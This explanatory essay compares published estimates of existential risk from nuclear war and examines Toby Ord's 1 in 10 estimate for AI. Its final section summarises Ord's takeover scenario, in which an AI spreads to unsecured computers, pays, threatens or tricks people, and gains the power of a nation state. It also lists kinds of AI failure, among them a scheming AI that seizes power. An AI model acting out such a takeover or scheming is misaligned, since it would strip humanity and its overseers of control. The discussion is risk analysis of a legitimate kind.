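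In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez guessed that survivors would regain today's level of technology by the slower routes within a couple of thousand years at most, since they would know it was possible and would have old machines to copy. At Ord's natural extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, twenty centuries would add an extinction risk of about 1 in 500. If the survivors were ten times as vulnerable, the added risk would be about 2 percent, as much as Ord's whole q.

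Small numbers alone would probably not delay the survivors' recovery for long. Rodriguez calculated that a population reduced by 90 percent could return to its old size in about 100 years at 1960s growth rates, or 240 years at the rates of early farming societies. Recovering from a 99.99 percent loss would take roughly four times as long.

Losing knowledge is more of a worry. Small populations can lose skills because each generation copies them imperfectly, and Rodriguez mentioned a group of Tasmanians who apparently lost the ability to make fire. She cited Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence of resilience, because some trains there ran again within two days of the bombing. But the rest of Japan could help those cities, and survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help.

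### A published sum over severities

Grilo combined Rodriguez's ranges with forecasts from Metaculus of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is to kill more than 10 percent, or more than 95 percent, of people this century. This is the same kind of sum as in the worked example, except that the chances already include the chance of war, so the total is r for extinction. Dividing each contribution by the chance of the loss gives the implied chance of extinction in the third column:

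| Share of people killed | Chance this century | Implied chance of extinction | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 90.4% | 0.06% | 0.053% |
| 10% to 95% | 9.22% | 0.88% | 0.081% |
| Over 95% | 0.384% | 43% | 0.166% |

The total probability of non-recovery is 0.30 percent, or about 1 in 330. More than half of it comes from wars that kill over 95 percent of people, which have a less than 1 in 250 chance of occurring.

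However, the 43 percent does not follow from Grilo's stated assumptions. For a war that damages both infrastructure and climate, Grilo assumes a 17.3 percent chance of extinction when 99.99 percent of people die, and lower chances for smaller tolls. Grilo also treats every toll between 95 and 100 percent as equally likely. Nearly all of that range lies below 99.99 percent, so the average chance of extinction across it cannot be much above 17 percent. It works out at 14 percent, but the published figure is 55 percent. Drawing a single straight line between the chances of extinction at 95 and 100 percent dead, without the point at 99.99 percent, would give exactly 55 percent.

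Similar errors affect the figures for less damaging wars. Recalculating from the stated assumptions lowers the 43 percent to about 6 percent and the total by nearly half, to 0.16 percent.

A third of this corrected total comes from population losses under 10 percent, which is hard to believe. Grilo's method treats some loss as certain, so this class includes centuries with no nuclear war, yet the method still assigns it a small chance of extinction. Without this class, the total is about 0.10 percent. The forecasts give a 9.6 percent chance of a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the implied q at that threshold is 1.1 percent.

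That is close to Ord's 2 percent, but the agreement is partly coincidence, because only Ord's figure includes unrecoverable collapse and the two use different thresholds. The forecasts are also questionable. Grilo notes that Metaculus users gave a lower chance to losing 95 percent of humanity from any cause than to losing it from AI alone, which cannot be right.

### How deadly nuclear winter could be

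To estimate the severity distribution from physical evidence, researchers have to judge how many weapons would explode over cities, how much would burn, how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, how far the world would cool and how harvests would respond. Errors in these estimates multiply, so if four of them could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the final result could be wrong by a factor of 81.

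In 2021 the US Congress authorised a review of this evidence, which the National Academies published on June 25, 2025, as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee set out four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, and followed each step from the fires to the effects on society. It concluded that major uncertainties and data gaps at every step limit what anyone can predict, and recommended that several research teams run their models side by side so scientists could compare the results. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

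The committee also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. That makes sense for governments planning for likely wars, but the extreme cases may account for most of q. If so, a better understanding of less extreme wars would leave much of the existential risk as uncertain as before.

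Whether nuclear winter threatens the world's food supply at all depends on which estimate of soot is right. In later work published in 2024, Grilo converted two research teams' results to the same units. Results from Toon's team imply that each kiloton of explosive power used on cities would put about 2150 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, while results from Reisner's team imply about 32 tonnes, a 68th as much.

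The 2024 work also estimated how much soot would cause a worldwide food shortage, using a 2022 famine model by Xia and colleagues. In that model, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2380 calories a day for each person in the second year, and 150 million tonnes would leave 1080. Both figures depend on people sharing food equally, wasting none at home and eating all the edible animal feed. Taking 1910 calories a day as the minimum, Grilo put the threshold for a shortage at about 84 million tonnes.

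At 121 kilotons, the average yield Grilo assumed for attacks on cities, about 320 weapons would produce enough soot to cause a worldwide food shortage if Toon's team is right. That is a small fraction of the world's 12,187 warheads. If Reisner's team is right, it would take about 22,000 weapons, so no war with today's arsenals could cause such a shortage through soot.

Even the worst of these winters would probably leave many survivors. After 150 million tonnes of soot, food shared equally would provide less than the roughly 1140 calories a day that a resting body burns, so everyone would eventually starve. In practice, people would share food unequally, and the same supply could support about 57 percent of the population at 1910 calories a day each. The real number could be much lower, because countries might hoard food, or higher, because the model leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses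 and foods that need little sunlight.

Some regions would do much better than others. In the same model, Australia's main crops and sea fishing together would produce 24 percent more than normal in the second year after 150 million tonnes of soot. Rodriguez cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but 5 to 10°C in the Southern. These differences are the main physical reason to expect survivors, and they make it less likely that every group would fail together.

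The National Academies left out radioactive fallout. Rodriguez starts from an older estimate that 10,000 megatons of explosions would spread lethal fallout over about 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals held roughly 2,500 megatons when she wrote, so she scales the estimate down to up to 7.5 percent of the hemisphere's land. A very large number of people could live in that area, but much of the world would escape lethal doses.

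### Oman's estimate of extinction from soot

Luke Oman's estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 was for a scenario with 150 teragrams (150 million tonnes) of soot in the atmosphere, which he had modelled in a 2007 paper with Alan Robock and Georgiy Stenchikov. He explained this estimate in *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), a question-and-answer piece, by comparing the scenario to the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago, which may have cooled the climate by a similar amount for a similar time. Humans survived Toba, and earlier eruptions of that size did not wipe out their ancestors.

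Oman thought survival would depend on the Southern Hemisphere, where people could live by fishing and less productive farming. He gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that the effects in the north would be materially worse than Toba's, but only about 1 to 5 percent for the south. If extinction would require a southern winter worse than Toba, his figures imply that humanity would die out in 1 in 100 to 1 in 5000 such winters.

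He acknowledged that his estimate was rough. He had never made one like it before, and later papers suggested that Toba had cooled the climate less than he assumed. If humans nearly died out despite this milder cooling, he said, extinction after a nuclear war would be significantly more likely. Two colleagues who replied to him gave no numbers but also thought the chance of extinction was very low.

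Rodriguez's range for a scenario with 90 percent of people dead and severe climate change is 100 to 10,000 times higher than Oman's estimates. Some of the gap comes from their starting points. Oman begins with a quantity of soot, while Rodriguez assumes that 90 percent of people are already dead and infrastructure is in ruins. But both consider the aftermath of a severe nuclear winter, and even a factor of 100 is a lot for the different starting points to explain.

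### An annual risk of 1 in 170 billion

In 2024, Grilo estimated that the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction is 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 170 billion, for a typical year between 2025 and 2050. This figure is far lower than the 2022 sum. It is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two estimates.

One estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, comes from historical deaths in wars. Grilo looked at how quickly wars become rarer as their death tolls rise, and extended the pattern to a war that kills everyone. The other, 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, is specific to nuclear war and multiplies three numbers:

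| Step | Grilo's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year | 1.31% | Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050 |
| The war leaves the world short of food | 4.22% | Simulation of weapons used, cities hit and soot |
| Humanity dies out, given the food shortage | 1 in 1,000,000 | Typical lifespan of a mammal species |

The 4.22 percent is low mainly because most of the simulated wars are small. Metaculus users gave a 39 percent chance that a war with at least one deadly nuclear explosion would involve more than 100, and an 11 percent chance that it would involve more than 1000.

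Multiplying the first two steps gives about 0.055 percent a year, close to the 0.05 percent a year that Ord's 5 percent per century implies for a full-scale war. Ord and Grilo therefore barely disagree about how often a very large nuclear war will happen, and almost all of their disagreement is about what would follow. Ord puts q at 2 percent and Grilo at 1 in a million, 20,000 times lower. Averaging with the historical estimate then lowers Grilo's result by another factor of about 90.

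Grilo calculates that Ord's estimate is 843,000 times higher than Grilo's own, using an annual figure of 5 in a million for Ord. Spreading Ord's 1 in 1000 evenly over a century gives 10 in a million a year, which would make Ord's estimate about 1.7 million times higher.

Some of the gap in q exists because Ord includes unrecoverable collapse. Grilo did not estimate that separately, but considered a worldwide collapse very unlikely and full recovery from one extremely likely. One reason was an estimate that the largest first strike any country could launch would destroy an area smaller than Portugal. This is weak evidence about collapse, though, because famine and the end of trade would reach far beyond the blast zones.

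The 1 in a million figure is the least convincing step. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so a species has roughly a 1 in a million chance of dying out in an ordinary year. Grilo uses this as the chance that humans would die out after a worldwide nuclear famine, when conditions would be far from ordinary. Oman's estimates are 10 to 100 times higher, although they are for nearly twice as much soot. The figure might still be about right, because humans are much more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but the lifespan of mammal species doesn't show that it is.

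The historical estimate has a different weakness. Grilo tested it by fitting a power law, a type of curve also used for deaths from disease, to the years with the most war deaths between 1400 and 2000. Those wars killed a small percentage of humanity, so estimating the chance of a war that kills everybody means extending the curve far beyond them. Several curves can fit the known wars about equally well and still imply enormously different probabilities for such a war. Nuclear weapons also existed for only about the last 55 years of the period.

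The method of averaging also affects the result. Someone who thinks each estimate is equally likely to be right should take the arithmetic mean, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times Grilo's result. A very low estimate can reduce the geometric mean almost without limit.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A general objection to figures this small comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An argument that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion only shows that the chance is one in a billion if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

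P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first product covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second the case where it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

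Most reports probably have a higher than 1 in 1000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and colleagues that between 1 in 1000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many errors also never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained mistakes. The problem in Grilo's 2022 sum is another example, and correcting it changed the answer by nearly a factor of 2.

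If the argument behind a near-zero estimate of the risk is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. The objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk is a good one when the estimate is moderate.

The formula has a large effect on Grilo's q of 1 in a million. Suppose there is a 1 in 1000 chance that the argument is wrong about how people would cope with a worldwide famine, and that if it is wrong, extinction would be 1 percent likely. The overall chance becomes about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Someone with more doubts could easily reach 1 in 10,000.

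It is harder to reach Ord's 2 percent by the same reasoning. That would take something like a 20 percent chance that the argument is wrong and a 10 percent chance of permanent loss if it is. Those are substantial beliefs about nuclear war, and they need more evidence than the fact that researchers make mistakes.

When readers raised this objection, Grilo replied that a model's predictions should affect how much weight it gets. Grilo also did not accept that humanity's short history sets a minimum for such figures. By that reasoning, someone born in 2024 would have roughly a one in a million chance of growing taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, because humans have existed for only about a million years. Grilo had also tried to allow for error by using wide distributions, and thought that unknown effects might lower the risk as well as raise it.

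The example about height is right, but it weakens the case for Grilo's number. We can be certain that nobody will grow that tall because bones would break, food would run out and the person would suffocate above the atmosphere, and any one of these reasons would be enough. Ord and colleagues make the general point that independent arguments reduce the chance that a conclusion rests on a mistake. The arguments against extinction from nuclear war include the number of survivors, the milder southern climate and the survival of humans through Toba, but they overlap because most of them depend on people in the Southern Hemisphere being able to feed themselves.

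Someone who gives 90 percent weight to Grilo's q of 1 in a million and 10 percent to Ord's q of 2 percent should have a q of 0.2 percent. With Ord's p of 5 percent, that makes r 1 in 10,000. With only 1 percent weight on Ord's q, r would be 1 in 100,000. Replacing Grilo's 1 in a million with 1 in a billion would barely change either result.

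## Estimates that count partial loss of the future after nuclear war

A nuclear war could leave humanity's future permanently worse without destroying it. Survivors might rebuild industry but live under harsher governments, or pass on a distrust of outsiders that makes later wars more likely. Ord's q of 2 percent excludes these losses because he counts only catastrophes that destroy humanity's potential entirely or almost entirely. A few researchers have estimated an expected loss, which is the average share of humanity's long-term potential that would be lost in a nuclear war, counting partial losses as well as total ones.

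### Denkenberger's 2018 model

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), David Denkenberger multiplied the annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war by the expected loss if one happened. He was working with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which plans ways to feed people when harvests fail, and wanted to know whether such planning was a better use of money than AI safety research.

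The estimated chance of war came from a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues. They traced the chains of error that could lead the United States or Russia to attack in the mistaken belief that the other had already done so, and estimated the probability at 0.02 to 7 percent a year. Their estimate leaves out deliberate first strikes, accidental explosions that escalate, and wars involving China.

The expected loss came from a survey. Denkenberger wrote to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes and received seven answers, one of them his own. The average answer was 17 percent.

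*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) later printed the question. The question asked how much a war between the United States and Russia "involving thousands of nuclear weapons" would reduce humanity's potential. The introduction mentioned extinction, failure to rebuild industry, failure to rebuild even cities, worse values that make later catastrophes more likely, and worse values built into advanced AI. Each respondent gave a single percentage covering all these outcomes, so the 17 percent can't be divided into permanent ruin and lesser harm.

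Aird records the model's result as a loss of about 0.29 percent of humanity's long-term potential per year. Dividing this by 17 percent gives an implied 1.7 percent annual chance of war, more than 30 times the 0.05 percent a year implied by Ord's 5 percent per century.

The figure is so high because Denkenberger averaged Barrett's range using a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The median is only about 0.4 percent a year, but a few very high values raise the mean to about 1.8 percent. A reader objected that 7 percent a year would mean a nuclear war every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with more than 70 years without one. Denkenberger agreed that the top of the range should be cut off because of this record, but thought about 1 percent a year was the right order of magnitude.

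### Sandberg's version

Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Probing the Improbable* with Ord and Hillerbrand, ran the same model with different inputs. He based the annual chance of nuclear war on 72 years without one. If every annual probability was equally plausible at the start, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (72 + 2), or about 1.4 percent, which Sandberg lowered to 0.7 percent. Aird reports Sandberg's result as a loss of about 0.051 percent of long-term potential per year, which implies an expected loss of about 7 percent if a war happens.

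| | Denkenberger | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale war | 1.7% (implied) | 0.7% |
| Expected loss if it happens | 17% | 7% (implied) |
| Expected loss per year | 0.29% | 0.051% |

Sandberg's result is lower by a factor of nearly 6. Differences in the estimated chance of war and in the estimated harm from it contribute roughly equally to the gap.

### From one year to a century

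Suppose the expected loss stays the same every year, and each year's loss comes out of whatever potential remains. Over a century, Denkenberger's figure then becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0029)¹⁰⁰ = 0.25, or 25 percent,

and Sandberg's becomes 5 percent. Denkenberger's 25 percent is above Ord's 10 percent for AI, and Sandberg's 5 percent is half of it.

But a single full-scale nuclear war would remove only 17 percent, so a 25 percent loss would require more than one, each removing 17 percent of what was left. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the first war might use up or destroy most of the warheads, making another on that scale impossible for some time. If only the first war counts, their inputs give an 82 percent chance of war over the century and an expected loss of 14 percent.

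Uncertainty about the annual chance of war lowers the total further. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3.5 percent a year, the chance of war over a century is either 10 or 97 percent, which averages 53 percent. A constant annual chance of 1.8 percent, the average of the two rates, would give 84 percent. The higher rate adds less than it seems to because the chance of war over a century can't exceed 100 percent.

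Denkenberger's lognormal range has the same effect on a larger scale. Sandberg also used a spread of possible values, and the last row below applies the one that the 2022 paper gives for his 0.7 percent:

| Method for the century | Denkenberger | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the average yearly loss | 25% | 5% |
| Count only the first war | 14% | 3.7% |
| Count only the first war, and allow for uncertainty about its annual chance | About 7% | About 3% |

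So Denkenberger's estimate can be above or below Ord's 10 percent without any change in how likely or harmful he thinks a war would be. He told one reader that he was thinking about roughly the next 20 years, and he wasn't trying to forecast a century.

### Why an expected loss is not an existential probability

Even a correct total for the century would measure a different quantity from Ord's. A war with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and no lasting harm otherwise, has an expected loss of 10 percent of humanity's future. So does a war that is certain to make that future a tenth worse. But q is 10 percent for the first war and zero for the second, which leaves humanity nine tenths of its potential.

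If L is the expected loss from a war, and m is the average share of the future lost in wars that are not existential, then

L = q + (1 − q) × m.

This slightly oversimplifies by treating an existential catastrophe as a total loss. With Ord's q of 2 percent and the survey's L of 17 percent, m is about 15 percent. Someone could agree with Ord about permanent ruin and with the survey about expected loss if they thought humanity would lose about 15 percent of its future in a war it survived. With Sandberg's L of 7 percent, m would be about 5 percent.

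L alone does not determine q. If surviving a war does not improve the future on average, L is an upper limit on q. If Sandberg's 7 percent is also right, q could be anywhere from zero to 7 percent.

An expected loss also includes harm that Ord would list under other hazards, such as an AI catastrophe that a war made more likely. Ord's nearest equivalent is his figure of about 1 in 60 for great-power war as a risk factor, although it still excludes partial losses. That figure is a third of Sandberg's 5 percent for the century and a fifteenth of Denkenberger's 25 percent.

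### The inputs in the 2022 paper

The later journal paper compares a revised version of the model with one for advanced AI. The expected loss of the future from a full-scale nuclear war is 42 percent in the version based on the survey and 7 percent in Sandberg's version.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the existential risk from AI in two ways. First, they took a total existential risk of 16 percent over the next hundred years and attributed 26 percent of it to AI, which gives about 4 percent. Second, they used a direct estimate of 8 percent. They gave the first figure twice the weight of the second, for a combined estimate of about 5.4 percent.

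The nuclear figures are conditional on a war having happened, while the AI figure already includes the chance that nothing goes wrong. To compare them, we need to multiply the nuclear figures by the chance of war, which averages about 0.6 percent a year in the survey version and 0.5 percent in Sandberg's. Both averages are lower than the 2018 rates because the paper takes account of the years without a war, including future ones.

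The AI figure is also close to being the probability of an existential catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues say that an AI catastrophe, unlike a failure of agriculture, would probably cause extinction or an irrecoverable loss. They count partial losses from nuclear war but do not separately count the possibility that AI leaves the future somewhat worse. A consistent comparison would count partial losses for both.

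The rise in the survey average from 17 to 42 percent is odd. The paper reports eight answers from 32 researchers, apparently the same survey with one more reply. If the first seven answers averaged 17 percent, an eighth answer of 100 percent would have raised the average only to 27. Either some people changed their answers or the method of averaging changed. The second is plausible, because the paper mentions using the answers directly instead of fitting a smooth curve to them. If that is the reason, the change of method moved the average by more than the gap between Ord's 2 percent and the original 17.

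### The 80,000 Hours estimate, then and now

McIntyre (2016), in *Nuclear security*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described the risk of extinction through nuclear winter and unrecoverable collapse as unknown. The profile nevertheless gave numbers for the overall harm. According to Aird, it put the chance of a significant nuclear war at 2 to 20 percent, and the reduction in humanity's future potential if one happened at about 30 percent:

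0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 percent, and 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent.

Aird was unsure what period the estimate covered. The profile gives 200 years, but 80,000 Hours usually discusses risks over a century, so the 200-year figure may have been a mistake. If it was correct and the risk is constant, the estimate for one century would be about 0.3 to 3 percent.

The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, instead puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at around 1 in 10,000, a tenth of Ord's figure. It also gives a 20 to 50 percent chance of a nuclear war of any size, and about a 1 in 10 chance by 2100 of one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. Ignoring the small difference in periods, the implied q at the 10 percent threshold is 1 in 1,000.

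The 300-fold difference between 80,000 Hours' 2016 estimate of 30 percent and its current estimate of 1 in 1000 doesn't measure how much its view of the harm from nuclear war has changed, because only the 30 percent includes partial losses. The thresholds also differ, since a "significant" war could be much smaller or larger than one that kills a tenth of humanity. Still, the current profile is clearly more optimistic. 80,000 Hours now considers extinction through nuclear winter highly unlikely, and guesses that indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to end in an existential catastrophe.

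The same profile mixes up the units in a table of estimates. It lists Denkenberger's and Sandberg's results as annual probabilities of existential catastrophe, and extends them to 20 percent and 3.9 percent for 2024 to 2100. The table gives Ord's estimate for the same period as 0.08 percent. Denkenberger's figure is not a probability of permanent ruin, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Denkenberger considered ruin 250 times as likely as Ord did. The profile's summary gives a range of 0.005 to 1 percent for published estimates of existential risk, which leaves out Denkenberger's and Sandberg's results.

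### Reasons to count partial losses

The main reason to count partial losses is that they could be large. If a war were certain to make humanity lose 40 percent of its potential, its q would still be zero, as long as a loss of that size didn't count as destroying humanity's potential. Someone who chooses which disasters to prevent by their effect on the long-term future should care about this war roughly as much as about a 40 percent chance of extinction, but a ranking of existential probabilities would leave it out.

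At first, Denkenberger modelled only the loss of civilization and the failure to recover it. In 2018 he added the chance that a traumatised world would fall into further catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, and the chance that advanced AI would make that world's worse values permanent. His estimate of the value of food planning relative to AI safety rose about tenfold, and he attributed most of the rise to these wider effects. Direct extinction and permanent collapse therefore probably account for less than half of the 17 percent.

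Denkenberger's views on nuclear winter support the same conclusion. In reply to a reader, he put the chance that a full-scale war would cause a near-total failure of existing crops at around 20 percent. If the whole 17 percent loss came from those wars, they would have to destroy 85 percent of humanity's future on average. The required loss is smaller if wars without a severe winter also do lasting damage, as he thinks they could.

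A slower recovery by itself removes very little of humanity's future. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a delay of a thousand years removes 0.1 percent of that time. A slow recovery matters more if people are in greater danger while it lasts. Denkenberger and colleagues mention exhausted fossil fuels and minerals, a less stable climate and a permanent loss of trust as reasons why survivors might struggle. A natural disaster could then destroy a civilization that had stayed weak for long enough.

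The largest partial losses would probably have to come from worse values, and something would have to make those values permanent, since most changes in values don't last for thousands of years. In one scenario from the 80,000 Hours profile, a war destroys the United States and other NATO countries, Russia or China becomes dominant, and transformative AI then locks in the values of that period. The profile says that lock-in on that timescale is very unlikely, and that it's hard to predict whether a war would improve or worsen values. Someone who expects such AI soon, and thinks it could make a government permanent, should give this scenario much more weight.

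A war might also reduce other dangers. Survivors could become more careful, and slower technological progress could give them longer to deal with new threats. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that a collapse before advanced AI arrives might prevent anyone from ever developing it, which would remove the risk from AI along with its benefits. Effects like these lower m in the formula above and could make it negative.

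### How much weight the guesses can bear

The usual objection to these numbers is that very few people supplied them. The 17 percent came from seven answers, Sandberg chose the 7 percent himself, and the 30 percent came from a single profile. Denkenberger compares the survey average with the 80,000 Hours figure, but the comparison only weakly supports either figure, because people in this small field often know each other's estimates.

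With only seven answers, one person can shift the average a lot. Suppose the answers were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 90 percent. The average is 17 percent, but the median is 5 percent, and without the highest answer the average is also about 5 percent. The real answers seem to have been skewed in the same direction. Denkenberger said that his own estimates were generally close to the survey's medians, and that using the averages made food planning look better than his own estimates would.

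Half of the eight respondents counted in the 2022 paper had links to ALLFED, and two were authors of the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues say that ALLFED members would be expected to overestimate the long-term harm of nuclear war. They also admit that asking for the "reduction" in humanity's potential assumes the effect is negative. They argue that the survey still includes more points of view than they could provide alone.

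The answers about smaller disasters give more reason for doubt. The survey also asked about a sudden 10 percent fall in world food production, which might follow a regional nuclear war or an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. The average expected loss was 5 percent of humanity's long-term potential in 2018 and 13 percent in the 2022 paper. Sandberg's estimate in that paper was 0.03 percent, more than 400 times lower, although for full-scale nuclear war he differed from the survey by only a factor of 6. Historians have had two centuries to study the effects of the earlier eruption, but nobody can say whether it reduced humanity's long-term potential by 5 percent or not at all.

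Ord's q is also one person's judgement, so the small number of contributors isn't by itself a reason to prefer existential probabilities. But an expected loss requires more judgements, because the estimator has to decide the chance of permanent ruin, how much worse every other outcome would be, and whether the damage would last. Leaving partial losses out is a judgement too, because it sets m at zero. If the average loss from survivable wars were even 1 percent of the future, Ord's 2 percent would become an expected loss of about 3 percent.

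## Toby Ord's 1 in 10 for AI

Ord split his AI estimate into two factors in the same interview in which he split the nuclear one. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity had about a 50 percent chance of creating something more intelligent than itself in the next hundred years. If it did, it would have only an 80 percent chance of coming through the transition in charge of its own future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of losing control:

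r = 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 1 in 10.

This resembles the nuclear calculation, 5 percent times 2 percent, but the factors mean different things. The nuclear 2 percent is the chance that the catastrophe of a full-scale war proves permanent. The arrival of a superhuman machine is not in itself a catastrophe, and Ord sees an 80 percent chance that humanity stays in charge afterwards. His 20 percent is the chance that a disaster follows at all, and he gave no separate chance of recovering from one.

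### Where the 50 and the 20 come from

Ord took the 50 percent mainly from expert opinion. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an article drawn from his book, cites a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The chance should be higher by 2120, the end of Ord's hundred years, so his 50 percent looks slightly low for the evidence he cited. The difference may be reasonable if a machine that outthinks humanity as a whole would take longer to build than one that can do every job.

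The 20 percent has weaker support. Ord's main reason was that researchers trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. But these researchers are probably more worried than most people, since worry is a common reason to take up the subject. Their pessimism should therefore count for less as evidence than the views of the nuclear winter researchers who reassured Ord about extinction.

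Koehler noticed that Ord's estimates tend to be higher for hazards with less precedent. Ord agreed that the connection was strong, because a long record can confirm that a danger is rare. Humanity has no record of living alongside machines more intelligent than itself, so there is no comparable evidence to lower the 20 percent. Part of the gap between Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war therefore comes from knowing less about AI.

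Koehler also found it odd that people would build something with a 1 in 5 chance of ruining everything, when nobody wants that outcome. Ord replied that countries had strategic reasons to build nuclear arsenals despite the danger. He also expected developers to disagree about the risk, and those with the lowest estimates to go ahead. The 1 in 5 chance therefore applies to machines that somebody chose to build, perhaps because they underestimated the danger.

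Ord said that an estimate of 2 percent for the total risk from AI would not be so different from his 10 percent, because in such an uncertain area it takes little evidence to shift an estimate by a factor of 5. The difference would still matter for the comparison with nuclear war, since at 2 percent AI would be 20 times as great a risk instead of 100 times.

### Why dividing gives no q for AI

To find q by division, we need p, the chance of an AI catastrophe of some stated kind, whether or not humanity recovers from it. Ord's description of how an AI system might take over includes several events that could count as the catastrophe. The system spreads to millions of unsecured computers, then gets people to act for it by paying, threatening or tricking them. It builds something like a huge criminal underworld and eventually has the power of a nation state. By then it would be almost impossible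 to eradicate. People might defeat it earlier, but after it had done enormous damage. p would include those cases, but Ord gave no probability for any intermediate stage.

He also described the 20 percent in two ways. He asked for the chance that "we lose our whole potential", but answered with the chance that humanity does not stay in charge of its future. The two are equal only if every loss of control is both harmful and permanent. Suppose people would eventually regain control in a quarter of cases:

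| What Ord's 10% counts | Chance of losing control (p) | Chance that the loss is permanent (q) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only permanent losses | 13.3% | 75% | 10% |
| Every loss of control | 10% | 75% | 7.5% |

The first reading fits his words better. He spoke of losing control "in a negative way", and he counted it as a success if AI systems built a future that was excellent by human standards, even if humans no longer directed it. His event therefore includes the harm and the permanence. This makes q 100 percent by definition, so it does not measure how hard it would be to take back control from an AI system. Whether the loss would really be permanent is a separate question, which also applies to other people's estimates for AI.

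This also affects where preparation would show up in the two rows of Ord's table. Food reserves that helped survivors of a nuclear war rebuild would lower his 2 percent. The AI row has no separate factor for regaining control from an AI system, so a plan for doing that could only lower the 20 percent.

### Loss of control without extinction

Ord said in the interview that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk. He thought it was unclear whether an AI would want to kill everyone, even if it had gone badly wrong, because humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. But Wiblin introduced Ord's table as showing each hazard's chance of causing human extinction, and many readers probably understand the 1 in 10 that way.

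That argument is only somewhat reassuring, because an AI that found humans interesting might keep just a few thousand of them. Ord did not say how many people he expected to survive. He also gave no separate probability of extinction from AI, so we can't tell how much of the 10 percent it accounts for. If extinction made up only 1 percent of his AI figure, it would equal his entire figure for nuclear war.

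Losing control to AI counts as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, because people who lived only to serve an AI's goals would have lost nearly all of humanity's potential. Ord compared their position with that of blackbirds and orangutans, whose future depends on what humans decide. His book would call this an unrecoverable dystopia. The nuclear figure consists mostly of extinction and unrecoverable collapse, so the two rows describe very different kinds of loss.

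Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so an irreversible takeover would count as one on the day it succeeded, even if nobody had died and most people had not noticed.

### AI disasters the figure may leave out

Ord's table has one row for AI, which he calls "unaligned artificial intelligence". Aird, who compiled the database of estimates, pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that the label could cover any combination of five things:

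- AI that is not even trying to follow its operators' instructions or values, such as a system that schemes to seize power.
- AI that is trying to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- AI that faithfully serves its operators but not the rest of humanity, as when a power-hungry group controls it.
- AI that follows the values people believe they hold, when those differ from what they truly value or would value after reflection.
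- AI that is not pursuing goals of its own but makes the world more dangerous as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear deterrence.

Ord's book concentrates on the first, which he considered the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentioned deliberate misuse and people gradually handing more power to AI systems, but did not say whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

Aird saw three possibilities. The figure might cover all five kinds, or only some of them because Ord considered the rest negligible. Or it might cover only some of them while the rest are substantial but have no estimate. The second is hard to believe, because Ord's table includes a one-in-a-billion risk from exploding stars, and he presumably thinks the misuse of AI is more dangerous than that.

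If the third is right, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10, possibly much higher. Aird tentatively thought that the first four kinds might all contribute substantially, and that none of them outweighed the other three combined. If Aird is right and Ord's 10 percent covers only the first kind, the total for the four is at least 20 percent.

In the interview, Ord split his estimate into two factors. Both depend on the arrival of something more intelligent than humanity, so they leave out disasters caused by less capable systems. If a simple AI system gave a false warning that led to a nuclear war, the loss would belong in the nuclear row. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI might belong in another row, "other anthropogenic risks", which includes dystopian scenarios and which Ord puts at 1 in 50. Even if that whole row concerned AI, adding it would raise the AI figure only to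 about 12 percent.

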